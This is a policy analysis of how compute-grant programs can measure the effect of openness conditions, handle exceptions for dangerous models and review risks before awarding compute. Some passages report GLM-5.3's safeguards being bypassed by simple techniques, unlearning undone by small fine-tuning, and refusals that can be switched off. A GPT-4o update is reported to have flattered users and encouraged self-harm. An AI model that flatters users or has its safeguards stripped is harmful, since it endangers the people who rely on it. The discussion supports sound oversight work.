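A program that scores its applications can do better without much extra work. Suppose it funds everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100. An applicant with 71 and one with 69 are probably very similar, since a different reviewer could easily have reversed their scores, but only one of them gets the compute. If the program follows up both groups, the difference in their later openness is a reasonable estimate of what the award did. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Where c is the cut-off score, the estimate is

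effect = release rate just above c − release rate just below c.

A hypothetical program checks, two years after its decisions, whether researchers have released the code for their main project. It counts teams that produced nothing as not having released code, so failed projects stay in the figures. It finds that 90% of recipients released their code, both overall and among those just above the cut-off.

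| Comparison group (invented) | Share that released code | Gap from recipients' 90% |
|---|---|---|
| All other researchers in the field | 60% | 30 points |
| Applicants just below the cut-off | 85% | 5 points |

The program's recipients are 30 points more open than other researchers, but only 5 of those points can be the result of the award. The other 25 are a selection effect. People who apply to a program with an openness condition tend not to mind openness, and 85% of rejected applicants release their code anyway.

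The design works only if nobody can place applicants precisely on one side of the cut-off. If reviewers raise favourites' scores from 69 to 70, the two groups are no longer alike. An evaluator can look for an unusual cluster of scores just above the cut-off and check that both groups released code equally often before they applied. The estimate applies only to borderline applicants, and the strongest applicants might respond to the award quite differently.

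Near-miss applicants often try again. XSEDE accepted about 70% of proposals on average and usually accepted the rejected ones in a later quarter, so many of its near-misses would soon have become recipients. This shrinks the gap. If a share r of near-misses win the same kind of award early enough to affect the outcome, then

observed gap = (1 − r) × effect.

If the observed gap is 5 points and r is 40%, the effect of the award would be 5 ÷ 0.6, or about 8 points. Dropping the successful reapplicants from the comparison would be a mistake, because it would leave only the least persistent or least fundable teams.

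The bigger problem for most programs is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two release rates p₁ and p₂ with the usual 5% significance test, an evaluator needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

teams in each group. For 90% and 85%, that is about 680 teams on each side of the cut-off. The whole NAIRR Pilot reached only about 900 teams and educators, according to Bruch, and most of them would not have been borderline. A single program could easily run this study correctly and learn only that the effect was somewhere between slightly negative and quite large. Several programs with similar terms would have to pool their data.

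### Separating the condition from the compute

Even a perfect cut-off study measures the combined effect of the compute and the condition, because applicants just above the line receive both and those just below it receive neither. The compute alone might make a team more open by leaving it with more finished work to release or spare money to pay someone to tidy the code. It might also make the team less open by giving it a model worth selling. A 5-point gap in openness could therefore combine an 8-point increase from the condition with a 3-point decrease from the compute.

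To separate them, the program needs recipients who get the same compute under different terms, and the cleanest way to decide who gets which terms is by lottery. Suppose the invented program removes the openness clause from a random half of its awards to borderline applicants, and 87% of that half release their code. The 5-point gap then divides into two parts:

90 − 85 = (87 − 85) + (90 − 87).

The compute accounts for 2 points and the openness clause for 3, which is a tenth of the 30 points the program might have advertised.

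The program should hold the lottery after it has chosen the recipients but before they accept. If applicants knew their terms in advance, the two versions of the grant would attract different people. Some recipients may decline when they see the clause, and the evaluator has to keep them in their assigned group. Otherwise the condition would look more effective because the comparison would leave out recipients who declined over it.

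Detecting a 3-point effect would take about 1,800 teams in each half, which almost no compute program could manage. But the number needed falls quickly as the effect grows. If the recipients were start-ups deciding whether to release weights, and the condition raised the release rate from 20% to 60%, about 20 start-ups in each half would be enough. It therefore makes sense to test a condition on recipients who have a reason to resist it. Among academics who already release their code, the condition can change little, so a small trial that found no effect would mean little.

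Some grantors will be uncomfortable imposing a duty on only some recipients, and may find it easier to impose it on all of them and randomise the details, such as whether the weights are due three or twelve months after the compute runs out. This would not measure the effect of having a condition at all, but it would show whether an earlier deadline gets models released sooner or just produces worse documentation, which is a practical concern given the months GPT-Neo spent in storage.

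### Looking for spillover

Spillover is the hardest of the three effects to measure, partly because it's easy to confuse with popularity. EleutherAI reports more than 100 million downloads of its models, which suggests the releases were useful, but someone can download an open model and build a closed product with it. Two teams in Google's testimonials did build openly on GPT-J. One adapted it to French, and the other turned it into a tool for writing Python code. Both teams also had free TPUs from Google, so their openness was not independent of the program.

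Larger trends are also hard to interpret. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model when it came out in February 2022, and by the end of the year it was tied for sixth. Other groups had clearly become willing to release big models. EleutherAI may have encouraged them, and some of its members worked on BLOOM, but the other developers also had their own reasons and, in some cases, their own compute.

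Research on access to data offers a better method. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers use confidential records at secure centres, which it has gradually opened around the country. Nagaraj (2023) used this expansion to study how access affected economists' work. Researchers who could use the records published more policy-relevant articles in leading journals. Part of the effect was spillover, as exposed researchers took up related topics and similar methods.

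A compute program could adapt this by looking at its recipients' departments. As awards reach new departments, an evaluator could check whether colleagues without grants begin to release more code than researchers in departments that have not yet had an award. The same check could cover recipients' unfunded papers, before and after the grant. If the program also randomised its terms, it would have to assign them to whole departments, because colleagues with different terms would influence each other. Spillover would also distort the cut-off study. If near-miss applicants start releasing code because successful colleagues do, the gap between the two groups narrows, and the study would understate the program's effect most where its influence had spread furthest.

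## Making exceptions when full release would be unsafe

If a grant produces a model that can break into computer systems, a recipient who releases it on time may do more harm than one who breaks the openness condition by withholding it. An evaluator who judges the condition by its release rate would still count that release as a success. The condition penalises a team for withholding a model, whether the model is dangerous or profitable. A grantor therefore needs an exception that covers dangerous models but not profitable ones, which is difficult because a model can be both.

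### The argument for an exception

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Some models and findings would make it much easier for people to cause serious harm.
2. Once a recipient has released them, nobody can take them back or control how people use them.
3. Holding them back would make the harm less likely.
4. The harm avoided would outweigh what the public loses.

If all four are true of a particular result, the grantor should not force the recipient to release it.

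There is already evidence of harm from open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Open weights may also cause harm in computer security. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German report on the release, the model scored 54.4 on a test of exploiting such flaws, up from 24.4 for the previous version.

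Z.ai released the weights two weeks later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. They published this for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models and so has an interest in the conclusion. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

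Developers can't take back a model's weights once they have released them. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. Safeguards built into the weights don't solve this problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge, which other researchers undid by training the models further on as few as ten unrelated examples.

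The premise that withholding a model reduces harm is weaker, because it depends on what people can already get. If an attacker can download an equally capable model, withholding another one achieves little. Tse and colleagues, who work at Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, therefore recommend measuring marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. This is the right comparison for a single decision, but over many releases each model can look harmless next to the one before it while the total risk keeps growing.

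Withholding a model also mostly just delays wide access to its capabilities. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, which can be enough time if someone uses it. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model, according to Fasano and colleagues.

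The strongest objections to such exceptions concern what the public loses. Outsiders can find faults that a developer missed or hid, and some research on how models work internally is impossible without the weights. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, enabled independent safety research on a system close to the frontier. Defenders also benefit from access. Z.ai says in *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) that GLM-5.3 found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. But the company reported this before it released the weights, so it is evidence for giving defenders access to a model, not for letting everyone download it.

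Restriction can also favour large companies, which can train their own models, while small firms and researchers in poorer countries often depend on models that others release. This is a good reason to keep exceptions rare, but it doesn't justify forcing a university team to publish something it considers dangerous.

Most grant recipients will never need an exception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Compute grants are small by frontier standards, so a general-purpose model trained on one will usually be below that level. The harder cases are specialised models, such as those for biology, and projects that fine-tune a powerful open model for a risky task, which takes far less compute than training from scratch.

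### Free compute and the GPT-2 replications

Google's free compute program ran into this conflict in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model in four sizes, but released only the smallest because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the "staged release" that followed, in which OpenAI released the other sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied the risks. The plan could work only if nobody else released an equivalent of the largest, 1.5-billion-parameter version before OpenAI did.

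In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated that version. In his post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he says the compute came from the TensorFlow Research Cloud, as the TPU Research Cloud was then called. Whenever he ran short, he mentioned it to the program's staff, who usually gave him what he asked for without a formal application.

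Shevlane, who interviewed many of the people involved, gives the fullest account of the episode in *Artefacts of Intelligence*. Leahy told him that he had almost given up because his TPUs had too little memory. When Google's staff asked for feedback on the hardware, Leahy explained that he was trying to build GPT-2 and needed a much larger group of TPUs, and they offered him one. He valued the compute he used at about $43,000. Google's published terms, as Stone set them out in 2017, did not mention safety.

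Leahy planned to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. OpenAI staff told him more about possible misuse, but he was still inclined to publish. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of highly advanced AI, then argued that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that developers needed to get used to caution before they built more dangerous systems. Leahy agreed and withheld the model.

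He also learned that his replica was much worse than the original. His *Addendum* reports that it scored 43.79 on a standard test of predicting text, where lower is better, while OpenAI's model scored 18.67. He still withheld it, partly because someone could save compute by using it as a starting point. But he had already released his code and a smaller model, which was still slightly larger than the biggest one OpenAI had made public by then.

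Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made the opposite choice in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues released the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of their tests. They argued that many other people could replicate GPT-2 as easily as they had, and that large language models were the best tools for countering machine-written text. They thanked the TensorFlow Research Cloud for the compute and added that Google's support was not an endorsement of their views.

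In their post, the students put the cost of training the model at about $50,000. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project had used about $500,000 of free compute, most of it wasted, because the team trained ten versions and the first was the best. He also said Google's staff were happy to help but wanted the students to release the model quietly, because the staff were worried about the attention Leahy had attracted. Gokaslan thought Google wanted more published work that showed off its TPUs.

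The episode shows that free compute can undermine another laboratory's restraint even if the grantor doesn't intend it to. Leahy says Google's staff knew what he was building, and Gokaslan says they knew his team planned to release its model. The program had no rule requiring anyone to consider whether to support either project.

This case does not show that Google's compute was necessary. OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Gokaslan said he could have got spare cloud credits from a friend's start-up, and that a patient team could have trained the model for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model, although Salesforce also had help from Google's TPU team.

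There is also little evidence that Google's openness condition caused the students to release the weights, since a blog post would have satisfied it and they wanted to prove a point about OpenAI's policy. The release led to no known disaster. When OpenAI released its own largest version in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It said it was following its original plan, but one of its senior staff told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success because it delayed public access to a model of this kind by about four to seven months, but by 2024 anyone could train a comparable model for around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

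Leahy could withhold his model without breaking Google's terms only because they were so loose. If they had required him to release the final weights within six months, he would have had to choose between following his judgement and keeping his agreement with Google. An exception for unsafe releases would have let him do both. It would not have stopped Gokaslan and Cohen, because an exception allows a team to hold back but doesn't require it to. A grantor needs a safety condition to require a team that wants to publish to hold back.

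### Forms of restricted release

The simplest exception is a delay, which helps only if someone uses the extra time to reduce the risk. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a good example, because Z.ai let vetted security partners test the model first and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. But the delay lasted just two weeks, and Anthropic's later tests suggest that the safeguards were still weak when it ended. A delay can also fail if the weights are not secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion online in 2022 while holding back the weights, which leaked 12 days later, before their planned release.

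A team can instead publish a paper and withhold the weights. Other researchers can then learn from the method, although they cannot check the model directly. How well this prevents misuse depends on how hard the work is to repeat. OpenAI's paper and the code it had released gave Leahy "basically 80%" of what he needed to repeat its work, and compute was the main obstacle to the rest. If a model was trained on a modest grant, anyone with a similar grant could overcome that obstacle.

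Giving vetted researchers access preserves more outside scrutiny. In 2019 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged OpenAI to give academics the full GPT-2. OpenAI shared it with four research organisations, in some cases under a non-commercial legal agreement, but this took long negotiations. Vetting can also be very light. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a GPT-2-like model that writes fake news, to study how to detect it. Researchers could get the largest version by emailing the lead author, who told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching for their names online.

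The grantor can host the model, so that researchers can send it queries without holding its weights. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, advised the UK government that any national compute fund should be able to do this. The host could monitor how people use the model and block dangerous outputs. Hosting also helps researchers who lack hardware, since BLOOM, the open model trained with a French compute grant, needs more than 350 gigabytes of memory to run. The main drawback is that some research on a model's internal workings requires more than queries, so a few trusted researchers might still need the weights.

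A licence that forbids certain uses offers the least protection. OpenAI's licence for the smaller GPT-2 models asked people to use them "responsibly" without defining the word, and Shevlane found no attempt to enforce it. Salesforce listed harmful uses that people should avoid but admitted that the list had no legal force. Even a properly drafted licence mainly restrains companies with lawyers and reputations, and is unlikely to deter a criminal who already plans to break the law.

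The last option is to release the weights only after the model passes safety tests. The tests have to include versions of the model deliberately trained to be harmful, because attackers can do the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under such tampering. Passing the tests is therefore useful evidence that release is safe, but not a guarantee.

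Any of these forms could also help a company protect a commercial secret, because withholding weights looks the same whatever the motive. A delay can overlap with ordinary business, as it did with GLM-5.3. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes the first stage as limited to trusted partners, while *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3* reports that the model was already available through a paid coding subscription. Z.ai had no grant condition to evade, but a company bound by one could earn money from a model while telling its grantor that the weights were too dangerous to share.

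| Form | Who decides | How a recipient could abuse it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | The recipient, unless the grantor sets the date | Sells the model during the delay and keeps asking for more time | The exception expires unless the recipient presents new evidence |
| Paper without weights | Usually the recipient, when it chooses what to publish | Calls a valuable model dangerous | Independent reviewers test the model itself |
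| Access for vetted researchers | Whoever holds the weights | Turns away critics and competitors | The grantor hosts the model or hears appeals |
| Use-restricted licence | The recipient writes it and courts interpret it | Bans competitors' products in the name of safety | The grantor approves the list of forbidden uses |
| Release after testing | Whoever chooses the tests and the pass mark | Puts off the tests or chooses ones the model will fail | The grantor sets the tests and a deadline |

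### A model clause and three test cases

NAIRR's "to the extent possible" would leave each team to decide for itself what counts as dangerous. A better clause would require a specific request and give the decision to someone with nothing to gain from secrecy:

> The recipient may ask to delay or restrict the release of specific material if full release would make serious harm substantially easier than it already is. The request must identify the material, the harm and the closest public alternative, and propose the least restrictive form of release that would address the risk. Independent reviewers appointed by the grantor will decide within 30 days, and the recipient may withhold the material until they do. An exception lasts up to six months and may be renewed. The recipient must publish everything else on time and state publicly that it has withheld something. If it uses the withheld material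 commercially, it must pay the program's full charge for proprietary use.

The last sentence is meant to make false claims of danger unprofitable. The hypothetical start-up, for example, would lose more by paying the charge than by releasing its model. A company with a more valuable secret might still pay, but under a program like INCITE it could have bought private use openly. A university team that makes an honest claim and earns nothing from its model would not owe the charge.

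Even with the charge, a company could learn from a withheld model and use those lessons in its next product, and the grantor would struggle to prove it. The reviewers need technical knowledge, and many of the best-qualified people work for companies with their own interest in the outcome. A small program would probably have to share a panel with other programs.

Suppose interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, discover which internal signals make a popular open-weight model refuse dangerous requests. They ask to keep the method private because an attacker could use it to switch the refusals off. The reviewers should probably say no. As Tse and colleagues note, attackers can already remove many refusals with a few steps of extra training, so the paper adds little risk, while developers could use it to build stronger safeguards. If the researchers have also found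 prompts that get past the safeguards on a company's current product, the reviewers could let them withhold those prompts until the company has had time to respond.

**A vulnerability-finding tool.** A second team trains an open model to find security flaws and write programs that exploit them. The closest public alternative is GLM-5.3. By Z.ai's own figures, which KIberblick reproduces, it slightly beats leading closed models at finding flaws but trails them by a wider margin at exploiting flaws. If the team's tool is no better than GLM-5.3 at either task, the reviewers should refuse the exception. If it is much better at writing exploits, the team could publish the paper and the flaw-finding part on time, and give the rest only to vetted defenders for six months. The team should also keep the details of unfixed flaws private until the software's maintainers have had a chance to repair them.

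**A biology model.** A third team builds a model that proposes molecules for new drugs. Heim and Anderljung describe a case in which scientists told a similar system to look for high toxicity instead of low. It suggested new toxins and predicted that some would be more toxic than publicly known chemical weapons. A short delay would not help much, because a software update cannot protect people from a poison. The reviewers could accept hosted access that blocks results above a set level of toxicity, and let the team publish its method and its ordinary drug candidates. They would first have to check whether others could cheaply rebuild the model from the published method. If so, keeping the weights private would achieve very little.

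If the team were training a language model to answer biology questions, it might not need an exception. Casper and colleagues report that removing hazardous material from the training data can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biological risks, and that one filtering method needed less than 1% of the compute used for training. A model trained on filtered data is also harder to make dangerous through further training, although Tse and colleagues warn that it can still use hazardous information that someone supplies later. Filtering would not work for the drug-discovery model, which needs to recognise toxic molecules to avoid them. The reviewers might therefore renew that exception many times, and the grantor should expect some of the models it pays for to stay closed for years.

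## Reviewing risks before compute is granted

A grantor can avoid some of these difficult exceptions by discussing the risks with applicants before it awards any compute. The drug-discovery team could agree at the start to keep its model on the grantor's servers, when the plan is still easy to change and the grantor can still withhold the whole award. To make safety part of selection, some grantors favour projects that study it, others bind every recipient to a set of principles, and Stanford University has held back research grants until applicants completed a review of their project's risks.

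### Favouring safety topics

The NAIRR Pilot's first call, in 2024, gave priority to projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". Its five examples of suitable research were testing AI systems, improving their reliability while controlling bias, making them more interpretable and private, protecting them from attacks, and aligning them with society's values while ensuring they meet safety guarantees. Projects in areas such as healthcare or education could be considered "secondarily".

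The next call opened on 6 May 2024, under the same administration, and safety was only one of the 13 focus areas that ALCF lists for it. Eight of these cut across AI research and five concern particular domains. The five are AI safety, reliability, security and privacy; cancer treatment; farming and power grids; manufacturing; and the environment. The pilot had more resources to give away by then, from both federal agencies and companies, which may be why it invited a wider range of work.

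A preference for safety topics directs scarce compute to people who already work on safety, and it may persuade a few others to try the subject. But applicants can relabel work they had already planned as safety research. The first call counted improving a model's accuracy and reliability as safety research, and a large part of ordinary machine learning aims to do that. An evaluator could check for relabelling by comparing the abstracts NAIRR posts online with the same teams' earlier papers.

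The bigger limitation is that a project's topic is a poor guide to the harm it could do. A team that studies attacks on AI models would have suited the first call very well, but might produce attacks that work on products people use. A team modelling rainfall would have been a lower priority despite posing almost no risk. Reviewers judged requests on six criteria, none of which concerned what might go wrong: fit with the theme, readiness, feasibility, need for the machines, the team's experience and the estimate of resources. Favouring safety topics can increase safety research, but a grantor worried about the other projects needs a rule that covers them too.

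### Binding recipients to principles

Google gives researchers free access to TPUs through its TPU Research Cloud. According to Google's FAQ, participants are expected to agree to conduct their research "in accordance with the Google AI Principles", a public statement of how the company intends to develop AI.

The rule applies to every project, adds almost no work to an application and doesn't slow anyone down, since approved applicants can start using their TPUs within minutes of accepting an invitation. But the FAQ includes no requirement to explain how a project meets the principles, and it mentions no reviewer or penalty for a breach. Google could presumably close the account of someone who ignored the principles, if it found out.

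Principles this general are also hard to apply to a real decision. The first principle in Google's original 2018 list was that AI should be socially beneficial. Connor Leahy could have cited it to justify withholding his copy of GPT-2, and Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen could have cited it to justify releasing theirs, since each side thought its choice would do more good. Google's staff could not have used the principle to decide which of them was right.

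The 2018 version did contain some firmer rules, listing applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 Google rewrote the principles and dropped this list, although the new text still refers to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The TPU program's FAQ refers to the principles without a date, so recipients presumably have to follow the current version.

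The revision changed nothing for most recipients, because they were not going to build weapons. But a recipient who wanted to develop a surveillance system used to face a fairly clear prohibition and now faces general language about human rights. The old list also fitted grants imperfectly. It described what Google itself would not design or deploy, and a recipient could have argued that basic research did not count as designing or deploying anything.

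The episode does show a drawback of making recipients follow a document that the grantor wrote for another purpose. Google changed the safety terms of its research grants by editing its company-wide principles, probably without thinking about the grants. A grantor can prevent this by copying the rules it cares about into the agreement. It could also replace some of the values with questions with definite answers, such as whether the project will produce a tool for identifying people without their consent.

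### A review that holds back the money

Stanford went much further in 2020. Its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which awards AI research grants within the university, agreed not to release money until applicants had completed an Ethics and Society Review (ESR). The grants were in cash, but the same arrangement could apply to compute.

The ESR fills a gap in the rules for research ethics. US universities have institutional review boards (IRBs), which protect study participants. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. They often don't review AI research at all, because much of it has no human participants. In *ESR*, a 2021 preprint, the Stanford group that designed the process (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues) describes grant funding as one of the few times a university has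 some leverage over researchers. A voluntary ethics service reaches only researchers who already care about ethics, and conferences that require ethics statements do so after the team has made all its important decisions.

The review has six steps:

1. Applicants attach a statement, often about a page long, to their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain what they will do about them.
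2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and passes on only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. Applicants see the comments but not the scores.
4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry its members most, and decides which applicants have to respond.
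5. Those applicants reply in writing, or meet the panel's chairs, and usually commit to specific changes.
6. The panel makes a recommendation to HAI, which takes the final decision and releases the money.

The exchange in the fifth step takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page. The panellists' first comments are anonymous, and the chairs handle the correspondence after that, so that nobody has to argue openly with a colleague.

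The most useful lesson for other grantors is that the statement should require a strategy for reducing each risk. The designers added this requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. A later version of the form, Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, suggests three parts for every risk: a description, a principle that researchers in the field should follow, and a commitment that puts the principle into practice. In one of its examples, the risk is that an employer or an authoritarian government might use new sensing software for surveillance. The principle is that the people being sensed should have control, and the commitment is to run the software on those people's own devices and keep the data there.

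Bernstein and colleagues describe three proposals that show how much the panel asked for. One team wanted to use satellite images and similar data for sustainability research. It recognised that armies or intelligence agencies in authoritarian states might adopt its models, but argued that those states could already collect better data, and promised to work only on sustainability. The panellists pointed out that the argument relied on an assumption about what malicious users would find attractive. They suggested further safeguards but cleared the project without asking for a reply.

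The panel was stricter with a team developing sensors that detect stress at work. The team had promised only to take privacy seriously. Its first reply to the panel explained how it would protect the study's data, but not what would happen once companies sold the technology. The team then committed to explaining the privacy features and their importance in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted this.

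The third proposal was a large one for AI tutors. The panel asked whose data would train the system, whether schools might use it to replace teachers, and whether rewarding it for keeping students engaged would lead it to stop helping those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, to test them with diverse groups, and to consult experts in educational equity throughout.

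### What happened to the first 41 proposals

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. The panel asked 16 (39%) to respond to its concerns, including all six large projects and ten seed projects. Three of the seed projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every proposal.

The review was meant to improve projects, so a 100% approval rate doesn't make it a formality. But because every project was approved, nobody learned what would happen if the panel opposed one. At least one panellist was interested in vetoing several projects. Under the later form of the review, HAI's leadership would decide any case where the researchers and the panel could not agree.

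In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, the panel raised at least one issue that the applicants had missed. These included 18 of the 25 proposals that it cleared without a reply. The table shows how many of the 35 proposals involved each of the most common issues.

| Issue | Raised by the applicants | Raised by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Data or users that do not represent everyone affected | 18 | 6 |
| Risks to research participants, which IRBs already cover | 14 | 6 |
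| Leaving affected people out of the design | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use, such as surveillance by a hostile government | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Bernstein and colleagues sorted the issues in the statements and comments into 14 categories. None of the named categories concerns theft of a model's weights or an AI system that its developers cannot control. Dual use is the issue closest to the dangers that justify withholding a model. Panelists look for the risks they know about, and the members of this panel came mostly from the humanities, social sciences, medicine and computer science. A grantor worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons would need people with other expertise.

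### What the survey can support

The Stanford group then asked researchers what they thought of the process. In *Ethics and Society Review*, the version published in the journal *PNAS*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) report that 100% of respondents were willing to submit future projects to the ESR (95% confidence interval 87% to 100%) and that 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project (37% to 77%).

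These intervals are wide because the sample was small. The survey went only to the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants, so it left out the large projects, all of which had to respond to the panel. People from 23 of the 35 projects answered. When all n respondents agree, the standard exact method puts the lower end of the interval at

0.025^(1/n),

which gives 87% for 26 people and 85% for 23. The published figures therefore fit 26 individual answers, with some projects supplying more than one, and 15 people who said that the review had influenced their design.

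The intervals also don't account for the 12 projects that never answered. If each had sent one reply, the share could have been as low as 39% (if all 12 said the review had no influence) or as high as 71% (if all 12 said it had some), rather than 58%.

Some of the respondents counted as "willing" were reluctant. Among those whose projects the panel had cleared without a reply, 37% said they would go through the process again only if required to. Everyone who had been through further discussion said they would do so voluntarily. This is encouraging because those researchers had borne most of the burden, but they were a small group and had all received their grants by then.

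"Influenced" could mean a small change or a large one, and the interviews give a better idea of which. The Stanford group interviewed 16 researchers from 15 projects. Four named a concrete change they had made, and two of them described significant changes. Another six were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five said the review had changed nothing, and one had already collected the data the panel was concerned about. On this evidence, the review had visibly changed about a quarter of the projects by the time of the interviews.

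Some of those changes were substantial. One interviewee was considering making privacy the guiding question of the research. Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) describes a project led by civil engineer Sarah Billington on buildings that sense how their occupants feel and adapt accordingly. The panel worried that employers would use the sensors to monitor staff. Billington's team began exploring new ways to anonymise the data and expanded its research into what people want done with it. She says the ESR deepened conversations about privacy that the team was already having.

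Her remark points to the main weakness of the evidence. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show what these teams would have done without the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge this in the preprint. They call their analyses exploratory, did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand, and report that a few people applied to the program because of the ESR. Those people would probably have thought about ethics anyway. The researchers were also judging a process they had to pass to get future grants, so some may have held back criticism, even though the interviewers came from outside the panel and promised confidentiality.

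The ESR's scores could support a better evaluation. The panel uses its 1-to-5 ratings to help decide who must respond, so an evaluator could compare projects just above and just below the score at which the panel starts asking for replies, as in the cut-off studies of grants. This would estimate the effect of the further discussion, but not of writing the statement, which every applicant has to do. It would need many more than 41 proposals, and the panel would have to follow the scores closely.

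A harder problem is that the survey measured reflection, not whether the review prevented harm. Nobody knows whether it did, and any harm might appear years later, in products made by people who never met the panel. The closest the survey came to measuring an outcome was finding that 73% of respondents thought the ESR had made public criticism of their project less likely. That gives a university a reason to like the process, but a project can avoid criticism and still do damage.

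It would be much easier to check whether researchers kept their promises. For example, anyone could read the stress-sensing team's papers and see whether each explains the privacy features. The Stanford group planned to have researchers report changes in their annual reports to HAI. To enforce the promises, a grantor would have to release the grant in stages.

### How the designers answer their critics

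The designers respond to some of these complaints by saying they never meant the ESR to police research. Margaret Levi, one of the ESR's chairs, calls it "more of a collaborative than a compliance model" in an interview with the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. She told HAI that decisions are ultimately up to individual researchers, who should have good reasons for them and a plan to reduce the consequences where possible. This seems right for the risks that usually come up at Stanford, such as unrepresentative data, because researchers know their projects best and most want to fix a problem once someone has pointed it out.

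Coaching is less convincing when a project could be seriously dangerous and the researchers disagree with the panel. Most survey respondents thought the ESR should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal. Eleven interviewees agreed to some extent, but five of them wanted researchers to have a proper chance to respond before any rejection. Some engineers worried that fear of possible harm would stop people from studying important questions. A medical researcher said that an IRB gets into real trouble if it approves harmful experiments. The ESR faces no such consequences, and this researcher was unsure how much authority it should have without them.

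The designers respond to concerns about academic freedom by saying that researchers can look for money elsewhere, but they concede that this response would be weaker if many funders adopted similar reviews. It is already weaker for compute, because a team that needs a very large machine may have only one or two public programs to choose from. A compute program that can refuse applications should therefore publish its criteria and hear appeals.

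Critics have also asked who gave a group of professors the right to decide what is ethical. Bernstein and colleagues recommend a panel of respected academics from across the university, but acknowledge that they had not yet involved people from the communities the research might affect. They also accept that the panel will miss things. They want it to make more risks foreseeable, and think that when a project goes wrong, the panel should admit what it overlooked and try to improve.

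Bernstein had expected researchers to complain most about red tape, and was surprised by how little they did. One engineer said the later rounds felt like busywork because the panel's questions were never going to change the research. More researchers wanted extra help, including examples, training and a clearer idea of how serious each problem was, which the panel's comments did not always give. The designers responded by adding a list of common risks and possible remedies to the instructions.

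### Five years of experience

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers seeking more than $67 million in total. Stanford HAI (2024) reports these figures in a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), written with the people who run the review. Bias was a risk in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Privacy was a concern in 45%, and harm from errors in the AI system in 34%.

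In one case in the letter, similar to the drug-discovery example, researchers planned a system to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While reading the ESR's sample risks, they realised that someone could use the system to design poisons. They offered to tell users what the tool was for and to monitor its use, but the panel wanted more extensive measures because the tool would appeal to malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the ESR for help. The ESR then began to develop its own framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

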